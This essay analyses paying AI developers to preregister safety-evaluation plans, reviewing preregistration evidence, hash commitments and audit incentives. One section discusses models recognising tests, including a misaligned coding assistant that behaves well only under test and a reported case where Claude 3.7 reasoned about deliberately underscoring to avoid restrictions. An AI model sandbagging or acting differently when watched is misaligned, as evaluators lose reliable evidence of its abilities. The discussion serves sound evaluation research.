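A fully liable developer, which has to pay for all the damage its models cause, already chooses r = 0.9, so moving to 1 costs it only 0.1. An award of 1 would attract this developer but not the ordinary one, so the sponsor would get little extra testing for its money. An award of 3.6 attracts both, but only the ordinary developer's extra testing protects outsiders, because the fully liable developer already pays for all its damage. Each ordinary winner saves outsiders 6, so if the sponsor counts its awards as a cost, at least 60% of the winners must be ordinary for the savings to cover the awards.

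More than 70% of the Challenge's participants had never preregistered a study before, but few scientists outside preclinical research had, so this doesn't show that their studies would otherwise have been weak. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 psychology studies that had won a Challenge prize or a journal's preregistration badge with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. Of the preregistered studies, 55% included a calculation of how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others. Their median sample was 216 participants, against 116. But positive findings were about as common in the preregistered studies (69%) as in the others (68%), and they should have been less common if plans stop researchers from hunting for significant results. Van den Akker and colleagues warn that more conscientious researchers may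 choose to preregister, so the prizes and badges may not explain the larger samples.

The best response is to set the standard above what careful developers already do, for example by requiring weeks of outside access instead of days. This is better than paying each developer for how much its testing improves over its last model, which seems more precise but would give developers a reason to test the current model badly.

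### Plans that only look rigorous

Judges can read the plan but can't observe r directly. Suppose a developer can write a plan that looks like r = 1 but would find only 70% of hazards. Following it costs 0.9 more than the developer's usual testing, so an award of 3.6 leaves a profit of 2.7, while 6 hazardous models per 100 are still released undetected. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes* (2026), warns that entrants in a contest judged by experts may focus on looking good instead of being good.

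*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises the same concern about checklists, which can turn into box-ticking once money or prestige depends on them. In a small example from preregistration, templates that recommended a sample-size calculation did not lead to larger samples, according to an earlier comparison cited by van den Akker and colleagues.

*Epistemic Norms* proposes random audits, so that developers who fake a plan expect to lose more as the chance of an audit rises. In the numerical example, if a caught developer loses only its award, the sponsor must audit three-quarters of winners to remove the profit of 2.7 from faking. With an additional penalty of 10, it needs to audit only one in five. These figures optimistically assume that an audit always exposes a faked plan. For some hazards, the sponsor can check a plan more directly by having the developer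 run its planned test on an older model known to have the dangerous ability. If the test fails to detect that ability, the plan deserves no award.

### Developers that decline to enter

A company with billions in revenue may hardly notice the prize money, and it may not want to promise in writing that it will delay a release. It may also worry about rivals learning its plans. Scientists had similar fears, and the Center let them keep their plans private for up to four years.

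Which developers decline the award matters as much as how many do. When a developer loses more by missing a hazard than by finding it, as in the numerical example, those that suspect a problem are the easiest to attract. One that puts the chance of a hazard at 0.4 chooses r = 0.8 without an award and needs only 0.4 to raise r to 1. But if a developer loses more by finding a hazard, perhaps because a rival would take the market during the delay, those that suspect a problem are the hardest to attract. With B = 120, a developer that puts the chance at 0.2 needs an award of 14 and one that puts it at 0.4 needs 18, so a voluntary scheme would lose the developers whose models most need testing.

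A reward can attract developers with more than money. On a discussion forum where Delaney posted the essay as OscarD, a commenter named Austin argued that a large prize matters less than actively seeking out entrants, giving fast feedback and making it easy to take part. Austin thought prestige might be the main reward of an annual AI safety prize, and another commenter replied that money can help establish that prestige. These opinions are based on essay contests and similar competitions, and AI companies may respond differently. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a sponsor could easily approach each one before settling the terms. Legal protection or easier access to customers might persuade them more than cash.

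### Prizes in AI safety so far

No organisation appears to have paid AI developers for evaluation plans before anyone knew the results, although a private arrangement between an insurer and a developer might never become public.

The UK AI Security Institute used a similar procedure in a bounty programme it opened in late 2024. Applicants first submitted a design for a test of dangerous autonomous abilities. Those whose designs passed review were to receive £2,000 for computing and build the test. They would then receive a further payment, typically £3,000 to £15,000, if the finished test met the institute's criteria. But the programme was for people who build tests, not for companies with a model to release, and most of the money depended on the quality of the finished work.

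Other prizes reward later stages of research. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for new safety benchmarks in a competition that opened in March 2024. The Echo Prize sets bounties in advance for repeating published AI safety results. Its organisers choose the results partly by what a failed replication would teach, so they too recognise that a disappointing result can be valuable.

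In his essay, Delaney argues for paying after the fact, so that funders pay only for work that proved useful. He thinks prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner and anyone can easily verify a solution. He is most hopeful about prizes for hardware that verifies how data centres use their computing power, and thinks public prizes suit sensitive areas poorly. Evaluation plans don't meet his conditions well, because usually only the developer can give anyone access to its unreleased model, and experts may disagree about whether a plan is good. This is a strong argument against a public contest for the best plan, but a weaker one against a threshold award, which works more like a subsidy with conditions and doesn't require judges to pick a winner.

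In unfinished notes, Breslav (2023) sketches a scheme that rewards the evaluators instead. In an open competition, many businesses would test each frontier model before deployment and earn bounties for the problems they find. The developer would cover the cost, the bounty would grow with the cost of training the model, and a model that failed the safety criteria would not be released. Evaluators would then have a reason to search thoroughly even if the developer didn't want them to. However, the developer would have to give many outside companies access to an unreleased model, and Breslav lists protecting the developer's intellectual property among the unsolved problems.

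## Fixing the plan and checking that it was followed

If a developer can change its plan after seeing the results, the plan does not bind it. In the sample biology test, a score of 46% has a margin of error that reaches 52%, which is above the upper threshold of 50%, so the developer must treat the model as dangerous. If the developer could quietly raise that threshold to 55%, the same score would be unresolved and it would only have to run an uplift study. The sponsor therefore has to lock the plan before testing begins and check afterwards that the developer followed it.

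### Three ways to lock a plan

The simplest way to fix the plan is to deposit it in a public, time-stamped repository, so anyone can later compare it with the report. Carro and colleagues point out that early feedback from reviewers also discourages evaluators from registering a test they have already run. If reviewers ask for even a small change, the old results no longer match the plan. But rivals can learn about an unreleased model from a public plan, and attackers can learn about the tests. The plan may also end up in the training data of a later model, which could then recognise the test.

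A developer can instead deposit the plan with a trusted third party, such as a government institute or whoever holds the award money. This keeps the plan confidential, and the third party can read it and object if it is vague. But everyone else has to trust the third party not to accept a late replacement.

A cryptographic commitment removes most of that need for trust. The developer runs the plan through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which examines the use of cryptography to certify AI models, lists two properties a commitment needs: hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string.

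A sponsor can combine these methods by having the judges read the full plan in confidence and the developer publish its hash. The public can later check that the developer and the sponsor did not alter the plan together.

### A hash commitment, step by step

Suppose the developer wants to commit to the 5% limit on refusals suggested in the previous section. It saves the character 5 in a file and runs the file through SHA-256, a widely used hash function. The result is 64 characters long and begins with ef2d127d. If the developer later changes the 5 to a 6, the result begins with e7f6c011, and anyone who compares the two strings can see that the file has changed.

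This commitment is binding but doesn't hide the number, because an outsider could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one gives ef2d127d. The developer therefore adds a nonce, a long random string, to the file before hashing it, so that an outsider would have to guess the string too. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which uses commitments to help settle disputes over who owns a model, recommends both a nonce and an independent timestamp.

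For a full evaluation plan, the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer adds a nonce to the approved plan and computes the hash.
2. It sends the hash, but not the plan, to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both.
3. The developer publishes this signed receipt and runs the tests.
4. It gives the plan and the nonce to an auditor, who computes the hash again and compares it with the receipt.

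If the hashes match, the auditor knows that this exact plan existed by the time on the receipt, but not whether the developer had already run the test. A developer could test its model in March, write a plan in April that suits the results, get a valid timestamp and publish the results in May.

The receipt also doesn't show that the reported run is the planned one. The developer may have carried out the plan ten times and reported only the most favorable run, or tested a different version of the model.

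Closing these gaps requires evidence about the run itself. A developer can commit to the model as well as the plan. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes committing to the model as the standard way to stop a company from switching models after an audit. The developer has to commit to the model before seeing the test questions, because otherwise it could train the model on them.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a more elaborate record for AI systems that assess grant applications. The system runs inside a protected part of a processor, which hashes the input and output, obtains a timestamp and signs the record with a key created for that session. The same method could show which questions a model received in a safety test and how it answered. It would not reveal extra runs on other computers, so to find those the sponsor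 would need the developer's computing logs or an outside evaluator with access to them.

### The protocols available

PREP-Eval, the template suggested in the previous section, comes closest to a complete procedure. Registration can be public or private. Pilot tests come after registration, so the record should show any changes they lead to. The final report must explain every departure from the plan.

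Carro and colleagues recommend their protocol for evaluations that will serve as evidence, for example in an audit. They consider it a poor fit for very short timelines. That would be a problem for an evaluator with only three days, as Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. They also do not cover how to turn results into a release decision. A sponsor would have to add this, since the promised action is part of what it pays for.

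In the STREAM checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they registered beforehand what would have falsified their conclusions. A developer could apparently comply by admitting that it had registered nothing. Readers would then at least know that the developer might have chosen its thresholds after seeing the scores.

NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is voluntary and covers the process from choosing objectives to reporting results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the government institutes' guidance mentioned in the first section, builds on that draft and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. They may adjust prompts between runs, for example to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, but they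 should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

PRML is a much narrower tool, a file format for locking the criteria of a test. Its developer describes it in a funding appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. The evaluator fills in nine fields before the run, and the software hashes the file and obtains an independent timestamp. Anyone can later check the receipt offline. The developer claims only that this proves "the bar was locked first", not that the result is correct. PRML does not yet have a standard way to link the locked criteria to evidence from the run. Adding one is the largest item in the proposed budget and would take $13,000 of the $30,000.

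One assurance firm told PRML's developer that the firm's assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If a trusted outsider holds the plan, a hash may add little. A hash is more useful when the public has reason to doubt both the AI developer and the outsider.

### How many evaluators commit in advance

Some evaluators already use preregistration. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute uses it to speed up its work while maintaining quality. The two available counts suggest the practice is rare, but both have serious limitations.

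*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public information on 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. According to the appeal on Manifund, the preregistration field was filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks, which means none, since one would have rounded to 0.2%. This second-hand figure probably understates how often evaluators preregister, because *Evaluation Cards* takes most of its information from documents that are already public and leaves commitments made before a run to separate systems that a card can link to. A developer could also preregister its own test using a benchmark whose record is blank.

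Documentation is generally poor. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for. When they compared paired reports by developers and outside parties, they found that the developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic settings needed to reproduce a result, and the outside parties had filled in 16.6%.

The other count comes from PRML's developer, who read all 29 case studies that Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox published in 2025 and 2026. The programme asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but the developer could work out the decision rule in only 3 of the 29, and just one gave an explicit number. Nobody appears to have checked this count, and the developer is raising money to solve the problem of missing rules. The count also measures only whether readers can find a rule, so participants may not have chosen even those three rules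 before testing.

### Tests run before the plan

A plan-based reward gives developers less reason to run secret pilots than a pass bonus would, because it pays the same whatever the tests find. But a developer may still want a favorable report. If a private trial shows that its model is good at hacking browsers but poor at hacking phones, the developer can submit an impressive plan for testing phones, collect the reward, and have nothing bad to publish.

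Such trials are cheap and hard to detect. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that running another version of an experiment on an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies, while experiments on people require recruitment and payment. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to influence a later estimate. Depending on the model, the wording and other choices, the results ranged from a strong effect, through none, to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could select several models that supported a preferred conclusion and present their agreement as confirmation.

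Vaccaro proposes that researchers state on a registration form how many prompts they tried, which models they used and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. An AI sponsor could require the same information and reclaim the award if it was false, but the sponsor would need access to logs to check it.

A stronger remedy is to register the plan before the model is available. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for researchers who use language models to classify data. These researchers can p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives the result they want. Under the proposal, they register their prompts and settings, then use the first eligible model released afterwards.

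To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues gave 20 models from four companies two tasks with known answers. In one, the models judged whether each of 100 scientific reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The researchers presumed that people had written all of them, and counted it as a hack if a model labelled at least 3% as AI-generated. In the other, the models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which of two days had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about 50% of the pairs, and the researchers counted it as a hack if a model chose that day in at least 53%. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each task.

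Most hacks failed on the next model, so the protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 in the review task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7%). These figures mostly come from models that were already available. The researchers also registered their own experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on its predecessor failed on it.

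A hack could still succeed by luck. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and settings (24%) crossed the threshold. Settings that had worked on one model worked on the next model 27% of the time, so searching gave the researcher almost no advantage over picking settings at random. In the review task, searching still helped somewhat. Successful settings worked again 26% of the time, while only 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold.

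Researchers could also register many plans and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the AsPredicted registry flags and blocks near-duplicates, while the Open Science Framework registry makes every plan public after an embargo. A sponsor can prevent this by paying only for the plan its judges approved.

The larger difficulty for safety testing is that a developer can use its own model long before release. To get the same protection, it would have to register its plan before training had produced a version worth testing. That point is hard to define, because developers test intermediate versions and often build new models from old ones. Withholding the test questions from the developer, as the previous section suggested, is more practical. The developer could still practise on similar questions, but it couldn't choose test questions that its model fails.

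Waiting for a new model also does not improve a weak plan. The hacks in the experiment often depended on the quirks of one model, but a test with too few runs would probably miss a rare hazard in the next model too.

### Runs that disappear from the report

A developer can also register an honest plan, carry it out several times and report only the best result. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, running the test five times raises the chance of at least one pass to 41%.

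*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to check claims that AI agents have made discoveries, accounts for repeated attempts by setting an error budget in advance. Every official run that starts uses part of the budget, even if it crashes. In the example, keeping the overall chance of a lucky pass at 10% over five attempts would require a test that a dangerous model passes only about 2% of the time. A developer that wanted spare attempts would therefore have to make each one harder to pass.

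### Deviations, surprises and empty plans

Carro and colleagues consider departures from a plan completely acceptable if the evaluators explain them clearly. That works for research, where readers can decide how much to trust the result. It works less well when a sponsor has to decide whether to pay, because a developer can usually find an explanation.

Suppose a model answers 72 of the 240 questions in the sample biology test correctly. Its score is 30%, and the top of the margin is just under 36%, so the result is unresolved. The developer then finds that 12 questions have faulty answers and removes them. If the model had been marked correct on eight of those 12, its score falls to 28% and the top of the margin to 34%, which clears the model for release. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but an expert who has not seen the model's answers should decide which ones to remove. The report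 should also give the result with and without the removed questions.

The sponsor could still pay the full award if the judges approve a change to the plan before the developer sees the results it affects. A developer that makes a change after seeing those results could keep the award if it also reports the original analysis and acts on the more worrying result. It would lose the award if it didn't report the change. Unreported changes are also a problem in medical trials, so the sponsor can't assume that registering the plan will prevent them on its own.

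The funding appeal for PRML on Manifund is a small example of a well-documented change to a plan. The developer originally promised to judge the project's success on 1 December 2026, by whether other testing software had adopted the format. The developer later moved the date to 1 February 2027 and allowed paid work to count as success. The appeal gives the old terms, the new ones and the reason for the change, so readers can judge whether the new test is easier.

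A plan that fixes the exact wording of prompts could produce a weak test, because nobody knows in advance which prompt will best draw out a model's abilities. The sample plan instead fixes the time, the tools and the method for choosing among prompts. Judges can also be more lenient about changes that make a developer more likely to find a hazard, such as adding a fifth week of elicitation or an extra test to investigate unexpected behaviour, than about changes that make it less likely, such as dropping a week.

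A vague plan creates the opposite problem, because the developer can follow it and still do almost anything. A timestamp does not help, since it only shows that the plan was not changed later.

Even a plan with a numerical target can leave out something important. Carro and colleagues applied their protocol retrospectively to a study that searched for prompts that made GPT-3, an older language model, produce false statements. The aim was to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to more than 70% with varied prompts. The prompts reached 74%, but most concerned a few political subjects, such as Republicans, Democrats and Russia. The team had set no measure of variety, so it met its target without showing how the model behaved on other topics. Judges need to catch such gaps before they approve a plan, because a later audit will find that the developer did what it promised.

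### When the model recognises the test

A developer can follow a good plan perfectly and still get a misleading result if its model behaves differently when tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

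They illustrate the problem with an AI coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code in real use. The company gives it 1,000 tests and releases it only if it passes them all. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, in tests as well as in real use, it would almost certainly fail at least one test. The chance that an assistant that passed all 1,000 is misaligned would therefore be less than 1 in 20,000.

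That reasoning fails if the assistant can tell when it is being tested. A misaligned assistant that always behaves well in tests passes all 1,000, just as a safe one does, so the chance that it is misaligned remains 50%. Even if it misses 1% of the tests, only about ten provide any evidence, and a perfect record lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 47.5%. More tests of the same kind then provide very little evidence for their cost.

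Real models show signs of this problem. In an example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 answered biology questions after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. Its written reasoning included a plan to stay below 50% by giving some wrong answers, and then a suggestion that the real test might be whether it followed instructions. The model submitted correct answers. An evaluator who saw only the score would not have known how close the model came to hiding its ability. GPT-6 Astra's frequent remarks about being tested raise the same concern, although a model can make such a remark without changing its behaviour.

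Some results are still useful when a model recognises that it is being tested. If it solves difficult problems that it has not seen before, it has the ability to solve them. But low scores on dangerous tasks and good behaviour in tempting situations are doubtful, and these are also the results that would allow a developer to release its model.

An evaluation plan should therefore include a check for whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators could read the model's reasoning, make the test environment more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The plan might treat a reassuring result as unresolved if the model shows signs of recognising the test in more than 10% of runs. This rule would miss a model that recognises tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. The developer should still receive the award if it followed the plan, but the sponsor should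 not describe the model as safe.

### How often the sponsor must catch a broken plan

In the numerical example, a developer might win approval for a plan with r = 1 and then secretly test at its usual r = 0.4, which saves it 3.6. If it loses the award whenever the sponsor catches it, following the plan is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught times the award is at least 3.6.

The sponsor has to catch at least 30% of broken plans if the award is 12, and all of them if it is 3.6. The cheap threshold award in the previous section therefore worked only because of the example's assumption that developers would follow their plans.

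The table also shows the effect of making a caught developer pay a penalty of 10 on top of losing the award.

| Chance of catching a broken plan | Award needed without a penalty | Award needed with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 36.0 | 26.0 |

The award must be at least 3.6 to cover an honest developer's extra costs. Raising r from 0.4 to 1 prevents damage to outsiders worth 6 per model. Without a penalty, the sponsor must therefore catch at least 60% of broken plans for the prevented damage to cover the award, before counting the cost of the audits.

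Small breaches are harder to deter. Testing at 0.9 instead of 1 saves the developer 1.1, almost a third of what it would save by testing at 0.4. An audit might have a 50% chance of catching a developer that ignores its plan, but only a 5% chance of noticing slightly reduced testing. With an award of 12 and no penalty, the developer would then expect to lose only 0.6 by testing at 0.9, which is less than the 1.1 it would save.

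Audits can also reject honest developers by mistake, perhaps because the sponsor misreads a legitimate change to the plan. If this happens to 10% of honest developers, the sponsor must catch 40% of broken plans, instead of 30%, for an award of 12 to work. A penalty makes these mistakes more costly for honest developers. With a penalty of 10 and the same error rate, the award would have to rise from 3.6 to about 5.1 before an honest developer would enter, and the sponsor would still need to catch about a third of broken plans.

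## What results-blind judging has achieved in science and medicine

Paying for evaluation plans makes sense only if judging a plan in advance leads to a better test. For decades, journals and drug regulators have locked in or approved study plans before the results exist, so their records are the best available guide. Those records are encouraging for plans that experts review, but much less so for plans that nobody reviews. Almost none of the evidence comes from experiments that could establish cause and effect.

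### Registered Reports

A Registered Report is a journal article whose study plan goes through peer review before the researchers collect data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the agreed methods. Authors can later make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval. After the study, reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists.

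*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 randomly selected ordinary psychology articles and found that the results supported it in 96% of them. In the 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018, the figure was 44%. The sampling error on that second figure is about 12 percentage points either way, too small for chance to explain the gap.

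Selection might explain part of the difference in results between Registered Reports and other papers. Researchers who want to repeat a famous experiment but suspect it will fail have a good reason to first get a journal's promise to publish, while those who are confident of a positive result don't need one. Registered Reports may therefore test ideas that are less likely to be true.

In the mid-1970s the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a similar format at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. This older case is easier to interpret because hardly anyone outside parapsychology expects the field's hypotheses to be true. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared articles in Johnson's format with the journal's other articles over 17 years and found circumstantial evidence that the format had reduced questionable research practices.

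Careless studies can also produce fewer positive results, because they can miss real effects, so it matters whether Registered Reports are better studies. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a comparison in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary articles. Half of the ordinary articles had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each reviewer scored one article of each kind on 19 criteria, eight of them before seeing the results.

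Registered Reports had the higher average on all 19 measures. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the methods, the rigour of the analysis and overall quality. The difference in novelty was slight, and the ordinary articles may actually have been a little more novel. These results are evidence against the worry that reviewers who judge only plans will favour dull studies.

Nobody assigned researchers to one format or the other. Including articles by the same lead authors makes it less likely that the ratings differ only because Registered Reports attract better scientists, but a scientist may save the most careful project for the stricter format. The ratings are also opinions, and the Center, which helped lead the study, promotes Registered Reports. Five years later, a review of research on the format in psychology, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process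 of Registered Reports* (2026), still called the evidence limited.

A plausible reason for the higher quality is that reviewers of a plan can get mistakes fixed before the study begins, while reviewers of an ordinary article can only point them out afterward.

### Plans that nobody reviews

Preregistration without peer review takes far less work, and its results are weaker. Van den Akker and colleagues compared prizewinning and ordinary studies, and also summarised earlier comparisons by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues. Both earlier comparisons mixed Registered Reports with plans that no reviewer had seen.

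| Studies with a plan | Positive results with a plan | Positive results without one |
|---|---|---|
| Registered Reports only (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| Both kinds of plan (Toth and colleagues) | 48% | 66% |
| Both kinds of plan (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 64% | 79% |
| Studies with a preregistration prize or badge (van den Akker and colleagues) | 69% | 68% |

The gap is widest where reviewers had approved every plan, but the four comparisons sampled and counted articles differently, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the review. Schäfer and Schwarz, however, found that the average effect was about as large in Registered Reports (0.18) as in other preregistered studies (0.22). One would expect a bigger difference if researchers were much freer to exaggerate when their plans weren't reviewed.

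Economics offers a larger test of how much the content of a plan matters. Economists can register a trial by filling in a short form, and a detailed analysis plan is optional. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 statistical results from 314 articles about randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had preregistered the trials in 83 of these articles, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without.

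P-hacking produces too many results just above the threshold for statistical significance and too few just below it. Brodeur and colleagues measured what share of results close to the usual 5% threshold were significant. The share was 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials than in other trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among preregistered trials, it was about 10 points lower in those with an analysis plan attached than in those without one.

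Journals' preference for significant results was also weaker when trials had an analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely if it was registered without one.

Trials with an analysis plan did no better on the first measure than unregistered trials. The 10-point gap may therefore reflect differences in the economists who only fill in the form as much as the benefits of a plan. The gap also disappeared at the looser 10% threshold, and Brodeur and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They also defined preregistration generously, counting any trial registered before it ended. Only 29 articles described trials registered before they began.

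Many of the registrations were too vague to constrain researchers. Some listed "health outcomes", which left researchers free to choose among dozens of measures, instead of a specific measure such as the number of cardiac arrests. About a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention.

Brodeur and colleagues warn that analysis plans might no longer be linked to credible results if journals made plans compulsory, because researchers who have to write a plan may put less effort into it than those who want to. Mellor, Corker and Whaley, in *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox*, argue that a practice should become easy, then normal, then rewarded, and only then required. They expect a mandate to fail if it arrives before researchers see the practice as normal. Rewards come earlier in that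 sequence, but a large reward could also lead researchers to write half-hearted plans.

### Heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had declared their main outcome in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

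Kaplan and Irvin also show how trials could report so many successes when investigators had not declared their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, nearly half of these trials could have claimed that the treatment worked.

Two other explanations for the decline fit the evidence less well. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival. Nearly all trials of this size had always been published, so researchers hadn't just started publishing failures that they would once have hidden. But other changes may also have contributed. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become more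 closely involved in running its trials. Because registration began for all the trials at the same point, the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline.

The dates in their list of trials suggest another reason for caution. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding in the 1990s. Many must therefore have been registered after they began. Registration could still have stopped the investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have improved the design of a trial already under way.

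Other studies disagree about the effect of registration in medicine. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys (2015), which found no change in the pattern of results near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration. They also cite Oostrom (2022), who found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias in drug trials, the tendency of a company's own trials to favour its product. Oostrom's finding is more relevant to AI developers because they also test their own products.

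### Researchers often break their plans

The previous section assumed that some developers would depart from an approved plan. In medicine and psychology, most researchers do.

The COMPare project, run by a group at the University of Oxford, checked the trials published in five leading medical journals over about four months in 2015 and 2016. All five journals had endorsed a standard for reporting trials correctly. The team compared each article with its registered plan and wrote to the journal whenever the two didn't match (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). It sent letters about 58 trials. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, across 67 trials, the articles left out 354 outcomes that the researchers had promised to report and added 357 new ones without saying so. COMPare counted minor outcomes as well as the main ones, so some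 of these changes probably made little difference to the conclusions.

Laboratory researchers are no better at following their registered plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports on an analysis of 385 registered plans for studies of electrical activity in the brain. Of these, 92 had led to a published article, and only 15 of those articles (16%) followed the plan completely. Peter Clayson, the psychologist who led the analysis, doesn't suspect fraud. He thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes that they expect to be harmless. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 registered plans with the articles that followed. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, and more than half added one.

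A sponsor of AI evaluations should therefore expect departures from most plans, including those of honest developers. If it withheld the award for every unreported change, it would pay almost nobody. A few changes do matter, however, so it makes sense to focus the audit on commitments that could change the conclusion if broken, such as the thresholds, the treatment of refusals and the number of runs.

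Outsiders could expose these breaches because both the plans and the articles were public. A sponsor that accepts confidential plans could publish each one, without its dangerous details, after the developer releases or abandons the model.

### Prizes and promises of publication

A few schemes have rewarded researchers for planning ahead. The Center for Open Science's Preregistration Challenge offered researchers $1,000 and attracted more than 3,000 plans. Because researchers chose whether to enter, the Challenge can't show whether the money improved their studies.

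The Center could have tested the prize's effect on the quality of research by offering it to a random half of the researchers who wanted to enter and following both halves. Any later difference in the quality of their studies would have been due to the offer.

In political science, the 2016 contest mentioned earlier, called the Election Research Preacceptance Competition, offered a prize, and several journals agreed to review the designs in advance. The *Journal of Development Economics* offers no prize, but since 2018 it has let economists submit a proposed study for what it calls pre-results review. If the editors accept the proposal, they commit to publishing the findings whatever they are. An article in a respected journal can make an economist's career, so this promise is probably worth far more to the author than $1,000, and it requires very little of the journal. But in both schemes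 the researchers chose whether to take part, so the effect of the promise can't be separated from the kind of researcher it attracts.

The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* describes a randomised experiment, now under way, on articles for which reviewers have requested new data or analyses. Half of the authors, chosen at random, go through the usual process. The others first submit a plan for the extra work, and if the editor approves it, the journal accepts the article in principle before they carry it out. By the end of May 2025, a pilot at seven journals had randomised 24 manuscripts, and five had received a final decision. These numbers are far too small to reveal an effect. The experiment is mainly meant to measure how long the process takes, though it also tracks how often authors report null results.

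### Special Protocol Assessment

Drug companies resemble AI developers more closely than scientists do, because they want to sell the product they are testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure, called Special Protocol Assessment, that lets companies agree on the design of certain studies with the agency in advance. They mostly use it for the large, late-stage trials they hope will show that a drug works.

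Before the trial starts, the company sends the FDA its full protocol and asks specific questions about the design, such as whether the main outcome is acceptable and whether the trial is large enough. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days. If the two sides agree, the FDA accepts in writing that the design is adequate to support an application for approval. It does not promise approval, since the trial may fail or reveal serious side effects.

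Once the trial has begun, US law allows changes to the agreement only if the company consents in writing, or if the director of the responsible FDA division decides that a substantial scientific issue has emerged that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. The company can also lose the agreement if it departs from the protocol or has given the FDA false information.

In 2013, the FDA used its right to withdraw from an agreement with Amarin, the maker of a heart drug derived from fish oil. They had agreed on a trial that would measure whether the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The drug did lower them, but by then other trials had cast doubt on the assumption that lowering triglycerides with a drug prevents heart attacks. Two of those trials, ACCORD-Lipid and AIM-HIGH, are among the null results in Kaplan and Irvin's list. Amarin didn't get the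 wider approval it had hoped for, even though it had done what it agreed to do.

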